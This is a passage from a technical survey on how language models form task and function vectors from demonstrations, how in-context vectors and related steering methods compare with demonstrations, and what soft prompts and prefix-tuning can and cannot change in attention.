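Todd and colleagues repeated this for every head, averaged the effects over 18 tasks, and kept the ten heads with the largest averages. Most of these sit in the early-middle layers and attend chiefly to the answers in the demonstrations. The function vector for antonyms is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on correct antonym prompts:

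$$v_{\text{antonym}} = \sum_{j \in \text{top 10}} \bar a_j$$

The heads are in different layers, but they all add to the same residual stream, so their outputs can be summed into one vector. To apply this vector, the software adds it to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the network (layer 9 in GPT-J).

With this vector, GPT-J gave the right antonym 48.2% of the time, about twice as often as with the averaged activation. The test included only words for which GPT-J gives the right antonym after ten demonstrations, so the vector recovered 48.2% of that ability. Including the other words changed the results little. Across six tasks with no demonstrations in the prompt, function vectors raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%. With shuffled demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-J's average rose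 from 39.1% to 90.8%. Results varied widely by task. GPT-J's vector for capitals recovered 83.2%, but the one for the past tense recovered only 19.7%.

The vectors also worked in prompts that were not lists of pairs. GPT-J almost never completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with an antonym of x. Adding the antonym vector at the last prompt token and at each generated token raised the rate to 67.7%. The English-to-French vector made the model continue "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours".

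### Why a function vector is more than a word offset

The king-and-queen arithmetic of word embeddings suggests a dull explanation: perhaps the antonym vector is just the offset from a word to its opposite. Todd and colleagues rule this out with a short argument. If adding $v$ turned "big" into "small" and also turned "small" into "big", then

$$w + v = w', \qquad w' + v = w \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2v = 0$$

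and a vector of zeros changes nothing. A single offset cannot produce antonyms in both directions, yet the function vector does produce antonyms. The later layers must therefore do the work, with the vector selecting which work they do. The layer results agree. Function vectors had almost no effect when added near the end of the network, where few layers remain to do that work.

The researchers also tested whether the vector simply favors likely answers. A substitute that favored the same 100 top words as the antonym vector scored 4.8%. One that matched the vector's preferences over the entire vocabulary of about 50,000 words scored 39.6%, against 48.2% for the original, so the full set of word preferences can reproduce much of the effect for antonyms. For capitals, the same kind of substitute scored only 29.0%, against 83.2% for the original.

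Function vectors support some arithmetic of their own. Take the task of naming the capital of the last country in a list. Todd and colleagues built a vector for it from three others:

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{first capital}} + v_{\text{last item}} - v_{\text{first item}}$$

The composed vector scored 0.60, compared with 0.32 for ten demonstrations and 0.15 for a function vector extracted from demonstrations of the task itself. But a vector composed the same way for translating the last word into French scored 0.06, compared with 0.45 for demonstrations. Each combination therefore needs testing before use.

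### Which heads drive in-context learning

Induction heads, the copying heads that Elhage and colleagues found in small models, had been the leading explanation of in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with the heads that make up function vectors in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked every head both as an induction head and as a function-vector head, then took the top 2% of each ranking. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and shared 5 to 15% in the other five.

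Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average over many tasks. Disabling function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than disabling induction heads, and the gap widened with model size. Disabling induction heads also hurt accuracy, but mostly because some heads are of both kinds. When the top function-vector heads were left intact, disabling induction heads in models above a billion parameters hurt accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. In the smallest model, disabling either kind hurt accuracy about equally.

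This evidence is somewhat circular because the score for function-vector heads already measures their effect on few-shot answers. Yin and Steinhardt reduced the problem by choosing heads on 26 tasks and testing on 19 others. Their result also explains why earlier researchers favored induction heads. Those researchers measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads matter more on this measure in all but the small models. The two groups were therefore partly studying different abilities, both called in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt did not test how either kind of head contributes in models far larger than 7 billion parameters.

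In training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but no heads changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more abstract one.

Other heads then have to carry out the task that the function vector specifies. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this in Gemma 2 2B with abstract patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. Adding the function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%, while random vectors of the same length gave 0.5%. When the researchers also switched off nine later heads that retrieve the required item, accuracy fell to 13%, because the model could not act on the rule even though it was present.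 *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the outputs of "symbolic induction heads" with function vectors. Switching off seven such heads only reduced accuracy from 86% to 65%, and had no effect for the pattern ABB, because the injected vector largely made up for their absence.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that the heads behind function vectors do not hold the model's most general representation of a task. The paper looked for heads whose activity stays similar when the same task appears in another format, such as multiple choice instead of an open question. The top 20 such heads barely overlapped with the top 20 function-vector heads, even though both kinds lie at similar depths. So a vector that makes a model perform a task is not necessarily the best place to look for the model's concept of that task.

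### When the vector forms

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, worked out how several demonstrations combine into one function vector. They blocked attention so that the last token could look at only one demonstration and the query, and extracted a function vector from that restricted run. Doing this for each of $n$ demonstrations gave vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and a weighted sum came close to the function vector of the full prompt:

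$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The average cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed vectors was at least 0.925. In runs without demonstrations, the reconstructed vector also had most of the original vector's effect on accuracy.

The weights depend on attention, and the model attends more to informative examples. For example, "A → A" fits both copying and capitalizing, while "b → B" fits only capitalizing. Wang and colleagues mixed two ambiguous examples with every clear one. In one past-tense task with ten demonstrations, the clear examples received 32% of the attention when demonstrations could not attend to one another, and 61% when they could. Information from earlier examples thus helps the model pick out the useful ones. Most of the resulting gain in accuracy came from this change in attention, and less from changes in the information the heads collected. The experiments,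 like many in this literature, used toy mappings from one word to another.

Task vectors exist only briefly. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, formatted demonstrations as "Q:" and "A:" lines and tried to extract a task vector from every formatting token in three Gemma 3 models. This worked at the colon just before the answer but almost never at the other tokens, even after many examples. Yet a simple classifier could identify the task from nearly any formatting token. Information about the task was available throughout the prompt, but it took a form that could drive behavior only when the model was about to answer. This matches what Ye and colleagues found for steering vectors.

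More demonstrations generally made the vector better, but it worked poorly on two of the 14 simple tasks, which required counting the colors or fruits in a list of three words. Even after 32 demonstrations, the vector recovered less than half of the models' few-shot accuracy on these tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which it may not condense into one activation.

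When a prompt called for a longer answer, with different operations on successive words, the vector covered only the first operation. Vectors for the later operations formed at the commas in between. Steering a model through a multi-part task may therefore require inserting a new vector at each boundary.

Small models trained from scratch show that task vectors are common but not inevitable. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained three-layer transformers to infer a linear function $y = w^{\top}x$ from examples, with each $w$ defining a different task. An extracted vector gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing, though full demonstrations did better. In deeper networks, the task information tended to spread across layers rather than sit in a single activation. Adding a term to the training loss that rewarded a usable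 vector at one chosen place produced a much stronger task vector.

Prompt format also mattered. Yang and colleagues found no task vector when they put an arrow-like token between each input and output, although Hendel and colleagues had found theirs at the arrow. Yang's group suggests that a language model has learned what an arrow means, whereas a model trained only on numbers gains nothing from one. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied another set of small transformers, trained on random sequences, and inserted a task vector from one sequence into another. The predictions followed the rule of the first sequence and the current state of the second, so the later layers took the task from the vector alone.

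### What one vector cannot express

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration, blended from all the original ones. They derive this for simplified transformers with linear attention, meaning attention without the softmax. On a regression task, one layer of such a model in effect estimates a matrix $W$ from the examples and predicts $Wx$ for a new input $x$. With $n$ examples the estimate is proportional to a sum of $n$ terms, $\sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}$. With one blended example $(\tilde x, \tilde y)$, only one term remains, and the prediction becomes

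$$\hat y \propto \tilde y\,(\tilde x^{\top} x)$$

$W$ has rank one, so the output always lies along $\tilde y$, and the query changes only the output's size and sign.

Dong and colleagues then looked for a task that no rank-one matrix could solve. Suppose a rank-one matrix $W$ sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$. Its outputs all lie on one line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ to both sides gives $x = cy = c^2 x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore swap two vectors only if they are identical or opposite.

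Switching the case of a letter is one such swap, since "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". The researchers tested several swaps on Llama 7B with ten demonstrations.

| Pair | Task vector, first to second | Task vector, second to first | Task vector, both ways | Demonstrations, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| English and Italian | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
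| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Present and past | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

With the case-switching vector, the model usually chose the right letter but could not reliably choose the right case, even though a single vector works well for either direction on its own. This failure is least clear for verb tenses, where the model also did poorly when given demonstrations.

Antonyms are also a swap, and on them the task vector scored 0.73, compared with 0.83 for demonstrations. Dong and colleagues treat antonyms as the case $y = -x$, which the proof permits. This is hard to take literally, because a word's embedding is not the exact negative of its antonym's, and evidence from function vectors suggests that later nonlinear layers produce the antonym. The proof holds for linear attention. It correctly predicted a failure that nobody had noticed in real language models,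 but it does not show that the failure is unavoidable in them.

*Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) trained one vector by gradient descent to make Llama 3.1 8B perform up to nine tasks, with no measurable loss of accuracy. This suggests that the limit Dong and colleagues found has more to do with the vectors that demonstrations produce than with how much a vector of that length can hold. However, the prompt in this experiment gave the number of the task to perform, whereas a case-switching model has to choose the direction from the letter itself.

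A second proof, in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), concerns how a model trained on $K$ tasks handles new ones. The model's task vectors for the familiar tasks span a space of at most $K - 1$ dimensions. Suppose the predictions for unfamiliar tasks vary in many more dimensions than that. To represent those tasks within the small space, the model would have to pack many of them very close together. Later layers that respond smoothly to their input give similar outputs for nearby vectors, so they could not keep those tasks apart. The model must therefore use activations outside the space to learn such tasks from examples, which means that mixing old task vectors cannot produce every new task.

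Several methods try to overcome these limits. Dong and colleagues inserted a separate task vector at every arrow of a prompt that still contained demonstrations. On swap tasks with four demonstrations, a 13-billion-parameter Llama scored 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with several, a small improvement. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) replaces the fixed vector with an operation that adds to each attention head's output and also scales it, and the scaling makes the change depend on the input.

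### Is in-context learning a kind of internal steering?

For simple word-to-word tasks, learning from examples works much like adding a steering vector. A small set of heads computes a vector from the demonstrations and adds it to the residual stream, which changes how later layers behave. A researcher can add much the same vector directly and get much the same behavior, and disabling the heads removes the model's ability to do the task from examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models examples and steering vectors as two ways of shifting the same quantity, the log-odds a model assigns to a concept.

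The inserted vector is still an imperfect substitute for the demonstrations. In the Gemma experiment with abstract patterns, its effect leveled off only when the researchers multiplied it by 25, making it far stronger than the heads' own contribution. The vector is also fixed, whereas a model with demonstrations in its context can reweight them for each query, form a new vector for the next part of an answer, and return to the examples for details the vector left out. Replacing the demonstrations with one vector reduces performance most on counting and two-way tasks, which seem to depend on access to the examples.

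## In-context vectors for style and behaviour

Demonstrations can teach a model a writing style as well as a word-to-word task. A prompt might show several insulting sentences, each followed by a polite rewrite, and end with a new insult for the model to rewrite. Many rewrites would be acceptable, and the whole reply has to be polite, so a vector that only helps the model choose its next word is of limited use. At the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou presented the in-context vector, a steering vector meant to replace such demonstrations.

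### From pairs of sentences to a vector

According to Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, the method works as follows:

1. Collect a few pairs of texts, $x_i$ without the wanted style and $y_i$ with it. For detoxification, $x_i$ is a toxic sentence and $y_i$ is its clean rewrite.
2. Run the model on both texts and subtract the activations, which gives a difference $d_i = h(y_i) - h(x_i)$ for each pair.
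3. Find the main direction of these differences, their first principal component.
4. Multiply it by a steering strength and add it to the residual stream at every layer and every token position.

The main direction is the vector of length one along which the differences are largest overall:

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \sum_i \left(u^{\top} d_i\right)^2$$

Difference of means would simply average the $d_i$. In the earlier example, the two pairs of cheerful and gloomy texts differed by (1, 0, 0) and (3, −2, 0). Their mean, rescaled to length one, is (0.89, −0.45, 0). The principal direction is (0.85, −0.53, 0), which lies closer to the second difference because squaring gives large differences more weight. One unusual pair can therefore pull the vector toward itself, a real risk with only five pairs, the number in the original procedure. (Textbook principal component analysis subtracts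 the mean difference first. Here that would leave only the direction on which the two pairs disagree, so the mean has to stay in.)

The formula fits $-v$ as well as $v$, so the software must choose the sign that points toward the rewrites. Since $v$ always has length one, the steering strength alone sets the size of the change.

In-context vectors steer every layer, unlike contrastive activation addition, which steers only one, so later layers receive activations that earlier additions have shifted. Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026) note in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* that the software also rescales the activation after each addition.

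The method moves the model away from a demonstration's input and toward its output. This makes sense when the two are sentences on the same subject in different tones, but less sense for antonyms, since no single offset works in both directions.

### Style against precision

Brumley and colleagues compared in-context vectors with function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of the attention heads that carry a task. They mostly used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. Four of the six tasks had precise answers: giving an antonym, giving a synonym, capitalizing a word and naming a country's capital. The other two, detoxifying a sentence and continuing a negative review in a positive tone, concerned behavior. GPT-4 wrote the polite and positive versions for the demonstrations.

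The test prompts contained only the input between "Q:" and "A:". Liu's group had added the word "Paraphrase:" to its prompts, but Brumley's group left it out to see what the vector could do alone. For each task they tried several strengths and numbers of demonstrations and reported the best in-context vector. They did not tune function vectors this way, because changing their strength made the text incoherent.

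Function vectors still won on all four precise tasks, and in-context vectors won on both behavioral ones. These are some of the scores:

| Task | Unsteered | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalizing, correct answers | 28.8% | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| Detoxification, outputs not classed as unsafe | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Positive continuation, outputs classed as positive | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |

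The last two in-context scores overstate how well the vectors worked. Those vectors came from demonstrations in the question-and-answer format and badly damaged the text. On a measure of variety in word sequences, the detoxification outputs fell from 3.49 to 2.74 and the positive continuations from 3.52 to 2.37. The researchers graded only outputs above 2.0 on this measure, and counted only vectors for which at least 60% of outputs passed. One non-toxic output that would not have passed came from a steered Pythia model, which answered a rude sentence by printing "A:" over and over.

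Readable output can score well even when it contradicts the original review. When a review complained about a car rental company's prices and clueless staff, the steered model continued with "great deals, friendly and knowledgeable staff, highly recommended!" The classifier checks only whether the tone is positive, so it doesn't penalize the contradiction.

Extracting the vectors from plain sentence pairs made the text much more fluent but weakened the steering somewhat. With these vectors, the results for positive continuations varied widely depending on which demonstrations were used, even when the number of demonstrations and the steering strength stayed the same.

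The format of the demonstrations mattered just as much on the precise tasks. For capitalizing, vectors from the original kind of pair scored 25.9%, slightly below the unsteered model. When Brumley and colleagues instead built each pair from two versions of the same question, one with the right answer and one with a random string of one to five words, the score rose to 66.5%. Subtracting one version from the other isolates what makes an answer correct, whereas the original method subtracted the input word from the output word.

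Both kinds of vector lost accuracy when the test prompt was an ordinary sentence instead of a question and answer. Function vectors were still much more accurate than the unsteered model on every precise task, while in-context vectors gave little or no improvement on some of them. Brumley and colleagues conclude that in-context vectors overfit to the style of the demonstrations.

They explain the split between the two kinds of task by looking at attention heads. The 20 most influential heads had a large combined effect on naming capitals and a small one on detoxification. Function vectors did well on tasks where this effect was large. A precise task may depend on a few heads, and a style on activity spread across the network. Consistent with this, in-context vectors always worked less well when added at fewer layers.

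But the function vectors did poorly on style partly because of where the researchers added them. Moving the vector from layer 11 to the middle of the network raised its average score on the behavioral tasks by about 10%, and adding it at two middle layers raised it by up to 21%. Adding it at more than two layers began to degrade the text.

Brumley and colleagues conclude that neither method can replace demonstrations in general. Their evidence is limited to six tasks and mostly to one small model from 2023. They also compared the steered model with the unsteered one, not with one that had correct demonstrations in its prompt, so the scores can't be used to work out how much a user would lose by switching to a vector.

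### Tests on newer models

Woo and colleagues measured this loss in November 2026 on twelve benchmarks in which the model picks one of a few answers, such as the topic of a news story or the sentiment of a review. The prompts with demonstrations contained five for each possible answer. The table gives the average accuracy across the benchmarks.

| | Llama 3.2, 3B | Gemma 2, 27B | Qwen3.5, 0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
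| Question alone | 73.5 | 82.2 | 61.0 |
| With demonstrations | 78.6 | 87.9 | 68.5 |
| In-context vector | 74.5 | 82.2 | 60.4 |
| Function vector | 73.5 | 85.0 | 56.9 |
| Iterative Vectors | 72.6 | 86.3 | 70.1 |

In-context vectors did about as well as giving the model no help, including on tasks that require longer answers. Llama solved 51.4% of grade-school math problems without help, about 52% with the vector and about 70% with demonstrations. On a Korean translation test, a standard quality score was 47 without help, 46 to 47 with the vector and 77 to 80 with demonstrations.

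In *COLD-Steer*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) found similar results on the seven behaviors that Panickssery and colleagues studied, including sycophancy and refusal. With 50 examples per behavior, the in-context vector left Llama 2-Chat's accuracy unchanged on five behaviors and changed it by two percentage points on the other two. Difference of means did better, raising accuracy on hallucination questions from 0.70 to 0.86 and on corrigibility questions from 0.62 to 0.82.

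Both tests may understate how well the vectors work. Sharma and Trivedi added the vector at a single layer, which Brumley and colleagues had found to weaken its effect, and tried no strength above 2. In the tests by Woo and colleagues, Llama was equally accurate with and without the vector on three benchmarks in all five runs, which suggests that the vector was too weak to change many answers. A higher strength might have helped, or it might have damaged the text as it did for Brumley's group.

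Neither group repeated the detoxification or positive-continuation test, so it is unclear how well in-context vectors change the style of newer models. The newest model here, Qwen3.5, dates from February 2026, but the version used has only 0.8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models.

### Two attempts at a better vector

One way to improve the vector is to think of demonstrations as a small amount of training. Sharma and Trivedi work out how one step of gradient descent on $N$ examples would shift the activation of a new prompt $x$:

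$$\Delta h(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \kappa(x, x_i)\, g_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $g_i$ is the gradient for example $i$, the change in its activation that would most increase the model's error. The number $\kappa(x, x_i)$ measures how much learning from that example affects the new prompt. If $\kappa$ is 1 for every example, every prompt gets the same shift, which is a steering vector. With a suitable measure of error, this vector is the difference of means. In-context vectors are a rougher approximation that keeps only the main direction.

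In *Iterative Vectors*, Liu and Deng (2025) imitate such training without computing gradients. They process demonstrations in batches, record how these change the model's activations, and use the changes in place of gradients. Each round refines the vectors from the one before, which makes them more stable. The finished vectors work without the demonstrations. Liu and Deng report significant improvements over ordinary demonstrations on four models.

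Woo and colleagues' results are less consistent. Iterative Vectors beat demonstrations on the small Qwen model and came within two points of them on Gemma, but on Llama they scored below the question alone. The low Llama score is due to one benchmark, in which the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. Llama's accuracy on it was 31.6% in every run with Iterative Vectors and 66.9% with the question alone. Another method scored 68.4% in every run, and the two methods' scores add up to 100%, so each method apparently made the model give a single answer to every question. Without this benchmark, Llama's average is 76.4 with Iterative Vectors, 74.1 with the question alone and 81.1 with demonstrations.

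Cai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demonstrations*, instead search for the best places to add a vector. Their method, Dynamic Vector, starts from the activity that demonstrations produce, as task vectors and function vectors do. (Cai and colleagues use "in-context vector" for all of these.) Given eight labeled examples, it proceeds in three stages:

1. Make eight prompts, each using one example as the question and the other seven as demonstrations. Record the attention output at the last token in every layer and average it over the prompts. This evens out the effect of any one example's position.
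2. Cut each layer's average into segments, by default as many as the layer has attention heads.
3. Choose which segments to use by trial and error. Every segment starts with a 50% chance of inclusion. The software draws a random selection, measures how well the model then answers the eight examples, and adjusts the chances in favor of selections that work. This is a basic form of reinforcement learning.

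At the chosen places, the software either adds the segment to the model's attention output or replaces that output with the segment, whichever works better on the examples. The model's weights do not change.

Cai and colleagues tested this on six classification tasks with three 7-billion-parameter models. With eight examples, Llama 2-Chat averaged 60.5% with Dynamic Vector, 45.5% with function vectors and 22.5% with task vectors. Without rotating the examples through the question's place, Dynamic Vector's average fell to 55.7%. The following averages over all three models compare Dynamic Vector with ordinary demonstrations.

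| Labeled examples | Demonstrations | Dynamic Vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51.2% | 55.5% |
| 8 | 56.1% | 60.9% |
| 16 | 65.0% | 65.1% |

About four fifths of Dynamic Vector's advantage at eight examples comes from one task, deciding whether a news headline is sarcastic. On that task, the three models were right only 24 to 35% of the time with demonstrations. Dynamic Vector raised this to between 49 and 54%, about what guessing between the two answers would achieve. On movie-review sentiment with four examples, Llama scored 90.2% with demonstrations and 55.6% with the vector. With 16 examples, Dynamic Vector was ahead on two models and nearly eight points behind on Qwen2. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly classification and have yet to try harder tasks, such as dialogue and multi-step reasoning.

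### Why one fixed vector falls short

In-context vectors, Iterative Vectors and Dynamic Vector all make the same change for every question. Woo and colleagues argue that demonstrations do not act this way, and their argument follows from how attention works. Take one attention head at token $t$. Without demonstrations, its output is $z_t$. With them, a share $\lambda_t$ of its attention goes to the demonstrations, and $r_t$ is the weighted average of the values it reads there. If the demonstrations left the question's own tokens unchanged, the head's output would change by

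$$\Delta z_t = \lambda_t\,(r_t - z_t)$$

In practice the formula needs another term, because the demonstrations also change how the model represents the question. Even without it, the formula gives a different result for each token and each question. If a head does not attend to the demonstrations at some token, its output there should not change, but a fixed vector changes it anyway.

To test how much this matters, Woo and colleagues recorded the change that demonstrations caused in attention outputs on a set of practice questions. They then predicted this change from the outputs without demonstrations, written $Z$:

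$$\Delta O \approx Z\,\Delta W + \Delta b$$

The vector $\Delta b$ is the same for every input, while the matrix $\Delta W$ makes the change depend on the input. Llama's average accuracy was 72.8 with only the vector, slightly below the 73.5 for the question alone. It was 80.6 with only the matrix and 80.7 with both. The vector in this comparison is the average change, so it comes from the same data as the matrix. This is the clearest evidence that using one vector for every input is itself a problem, apart from any flaws in how the vector is computed.

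The version with both parts, which Woo and colleagues call Attention-Patching, beat the demonstrations' score of 78.6 on Llama. But in addition to the five demonstrations, it used 25 practice questions with answers for each possible answer. It also changes the model's weights, so it is harder to undo than steering.

The results in *COLD-Steer* fit the same explanation. Sharma and Trivedi's most successful method estimates a separate shift for each prompt, and it raised Llama 2-Chat's accuracy on hallucination questions to 0.96. It requires storing a set of gradients as large as the model and running the model twice on every prompt. The method also learns from the examples differently than the in-context vector does, so adapting to the prompt may not account for all of the gain.

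### Steering the demonstrations themselves

A vector can also make demonstrations that stay in the prompt more effective. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) study the case where questions are in languages such as Swahili or Basque but the available demonstrations are in English. Models do worse with English demonstrations than with demonstrations in the language of the question.

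Their vector represents a language rather than a task. They run the model on six English questions with answers, then on the same six with the questions translated into the target language. They average each run's activations over all tokens and subtract the English average from the translated one. They repeat this for many sets of six and average the differences to get one vector per language. At run time, they add the vector at one layer. Adding it only to the tokens of the English demonstrations worked best on average. This moves the activations of those tokens toward those of the same demonstrations in the target language.

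The following scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 are averages over 9 to 14 languages.

| Test | English demonstrations | English, steered | Target-language demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (MGSM) | 61.0 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| Arithmetic word problems (MSVAMP) | 65.8 | 68.6 | 70.1 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) | 61.4 | 64.3 | 65.0 |

Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters also improved on all three tests, by 0.7 to 2.9 points. In repeated runs on the grade-school math test, Llama's average gain was 5.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 to 7.8. Individual languages are harder to judge because each had only 84 test questions. Accuracy in Basque rose from 32.1% to 36.9%, which is four more correct answers, but remained far below the 52.4% reached with Basque demonstrations.

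Kirtane and Huang chose the layer, strength and positions separately for each language from 96 combinations. Such a search can find improvements by luck, so they repeated it with other vectors of the same length. Random vectors averaged 62.4 on the math test, 1.4 points above the unsteered model. Vectors from the most distant language averaged 62.1 and those from the closest language 63.6. Most of the 4.9-point gain therefore depends on using the vector from the right language, but some of it comes from the search or from disturbing the model at all.

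Having the model translate the demonstrations worked equally well, with an average of 66.1. Kirtane and Huang count 324 extra tokens per question for this approach because the model translated the demonstrations anew each time, but a user who kept the same demonstrations could translate them once. It is also a little odd to compute the vector from translated examples when those examples would work better as demonstrations. The method is more useful to someone who has ordinary translated text but no examples of the task. Vectors from general-purpose parallel sentences still helped on both math tests, and vectors from a different math dataset raised the average on the grade-school test from 63.5 to 65.9.

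### Shorter prompts, adjustable strength and combined vectors

The most obvious reason to replace demonstrations with a vector is that demonstrations take up space in the prompt. Woo and colleagues calculated that demonstrations of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens multiply the computation for each math question by 10 to 269, and they measured that the first word took 5 to 123 times as long to appear. In-context vectors added almost no computation, but the first word still took about 1.46 times as long because the software has to change and rescale every token's activation at every layer. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, six tasks of 1,000 questions each took 5 to 9 minutes with Dynamic Vector and 43 to 52 minutes with 16 demonstrations.

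These comparisons count the computation needed to process the demonstrations again for every question. When the demonstrations stay the same, software can reuse their key-value cache and process only the new question. Saving computation also matters little if the vector does not work as intended. On the math problems, using neither demonstrations nor a vector took less computation than using the in-context vector and was about as accurate. Kirtane and Huang's method gave more consistent gains, but it does not shorten the prompt.

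Adjustable strength is convenient because a prompt has no comparable setting for making a reply slightly more polite. But the usable range is hard to predict. Brumley and colleagues often needed a high strength to see any effect, and the strength at which the text broke down differed widely between tasks. They found no setting that worked well for every task. In the multilingual experiments, judging whether one sentence follows from another required the highest available strength in every language, while the math tests needed lower strengths.

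There is less evidence that in-context vectors can be combined, for example to make a reply both polite and concise. In their comparisons, Brumley, Sharma and Woo and their colleagues applied one in-context vector at a time. Vectors that work separately would still need testing together, because function vectors combined unreliably and the tone directions in *ORBIT* overlapped.

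## Vectors placed in the context

Some methods put vectors where the model reads its context, either among the word embeddings or in the key-value cache. Each later token's query then determines how much the vectors affect that token, whereas an in-context vector makes the same change at every token.

### Soft prompts, prefix-tuning and gist tokens

Li and Liang introduced one such method in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021). They left the model's weights unchanged and placed trained vectors before the text in every layer, so that later tokens attend to them as they would to earlier words. According to the short history in *Progressive Cramming* (2026), prefix-tuning matched full fine-tuning on text-generation tasks while training only 0.1% as many parameters. Also in 2021, Lester and colleagues tried a simpler version, the soft prompt, which places trained vectors only among the input embeddings. Soft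 prompts trailed full fine-tuning in small models, but the gap closed as the models grew.

A soft prompt has fewer numbers to train than a prefix. In gpt-oss-120b, one soft-prompt vector would contain 2,880 numbers, while a prefix entry with its own keys and values in every layer would contain 36,864. When Li and Liang trained only the embeddings, their results dropped sharply. They also found that adding prefix entries helped only up to about 200 for summarizing and 10 for describing tables in words. With little training data, starting from the activations of real words worked better than starting from random numbers.

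As Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) explain in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, every written prompt is also a soft prompt, because its words have embeddings. Every soft prompt is also a prefix, because the model computes keys and values from it in each layer. Neither statement holds in reverse, so training can find vectors that no written prompt contains. For example, using each of LLaMA 7B's 32,000 vocabulary tokens as a one-token prompt gave 24,426 different continuations. Petrov and colleagues found 46,812 by putting other vectors in the same position, without searching exhaustively.

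Mu and colleagues proposed gist tokens in 2023 to save computation by compressing a long instruction into a few input tokens. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) describes how they are trained. The gist tokens can attend to the instruction, but the answer can attend only to the gist tokens, so anything useful in the instruction has to pass through them. *SoftSkill* (2026) applies a similar idea to the written skill documents given to AI agents. It starts with vectors based on the document's text, trains a correction to them on examples of successful behavior, and keeps the version that scores best on separate tasks.

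### What one extra entry does in an attention head

The effect of an extra entry on a single attention head is easy to derive. Suppose a token's query gives the existing keys the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. Their attention weights and the head's output are then

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_r e^{s_r}}, \qquad o = \sum_j w_j v_j$$

Now add one key-value pair whose key gets the score $s_*$ and whose value is $v_*$. Its weight is

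$$a = \frac{e^{s_*}}{e^{s_*} + \sum_r e^{s_r}}$$

The weights still have to sum to one, so each old weight shrinks from $w_j$ to $(1-a)\,w_j$. The new output is therefore

$$o' = (1-a)\,o + a\,v_*$$

If the old output is (1, 0), the new value is (0, 1) and $a$ is 0.2, the result is

$$0.8 \times (1, 0) + 0.2 \times (0, 1) = (0.8,\ 0.2)$$

The output has moved a fifth of the way from the old output to the new value. Adding a steering vector of (0, 0.2) would have given (1, 0.2), leaving the old output intact. An extra entry always reduces the attention weight on the entries that were already there.

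The value sets the direction of the change, and the key, together with the token's query, sets its size. A token whose query matches the key poorly hardly changes. Woo and colleagues' formula for demonstrations is the same identity with many entries instead of one. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He et al., 2021) had already used this identity, and it describes $a$ as a gate that controls how much of the prefix gets through.

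### What a prefix cannot teach

Petrov and colleagues used this identity to derive a limit on what a prefix can do. All the old weights shrink by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. If a head at "was" attends to "soup" twice as much as to "restaurant", no prefix can change that ratio in that layer. A prefix of one entry can only pull the head's output toward one fixed vector, and a longer prefix can only pull it toward a mixture of several. Fine-tuning can change the whole pattern of attention, because it can change the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

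A small transformer with one layer and one head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix-tuning scored 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first, and the prefix could not reverse this.

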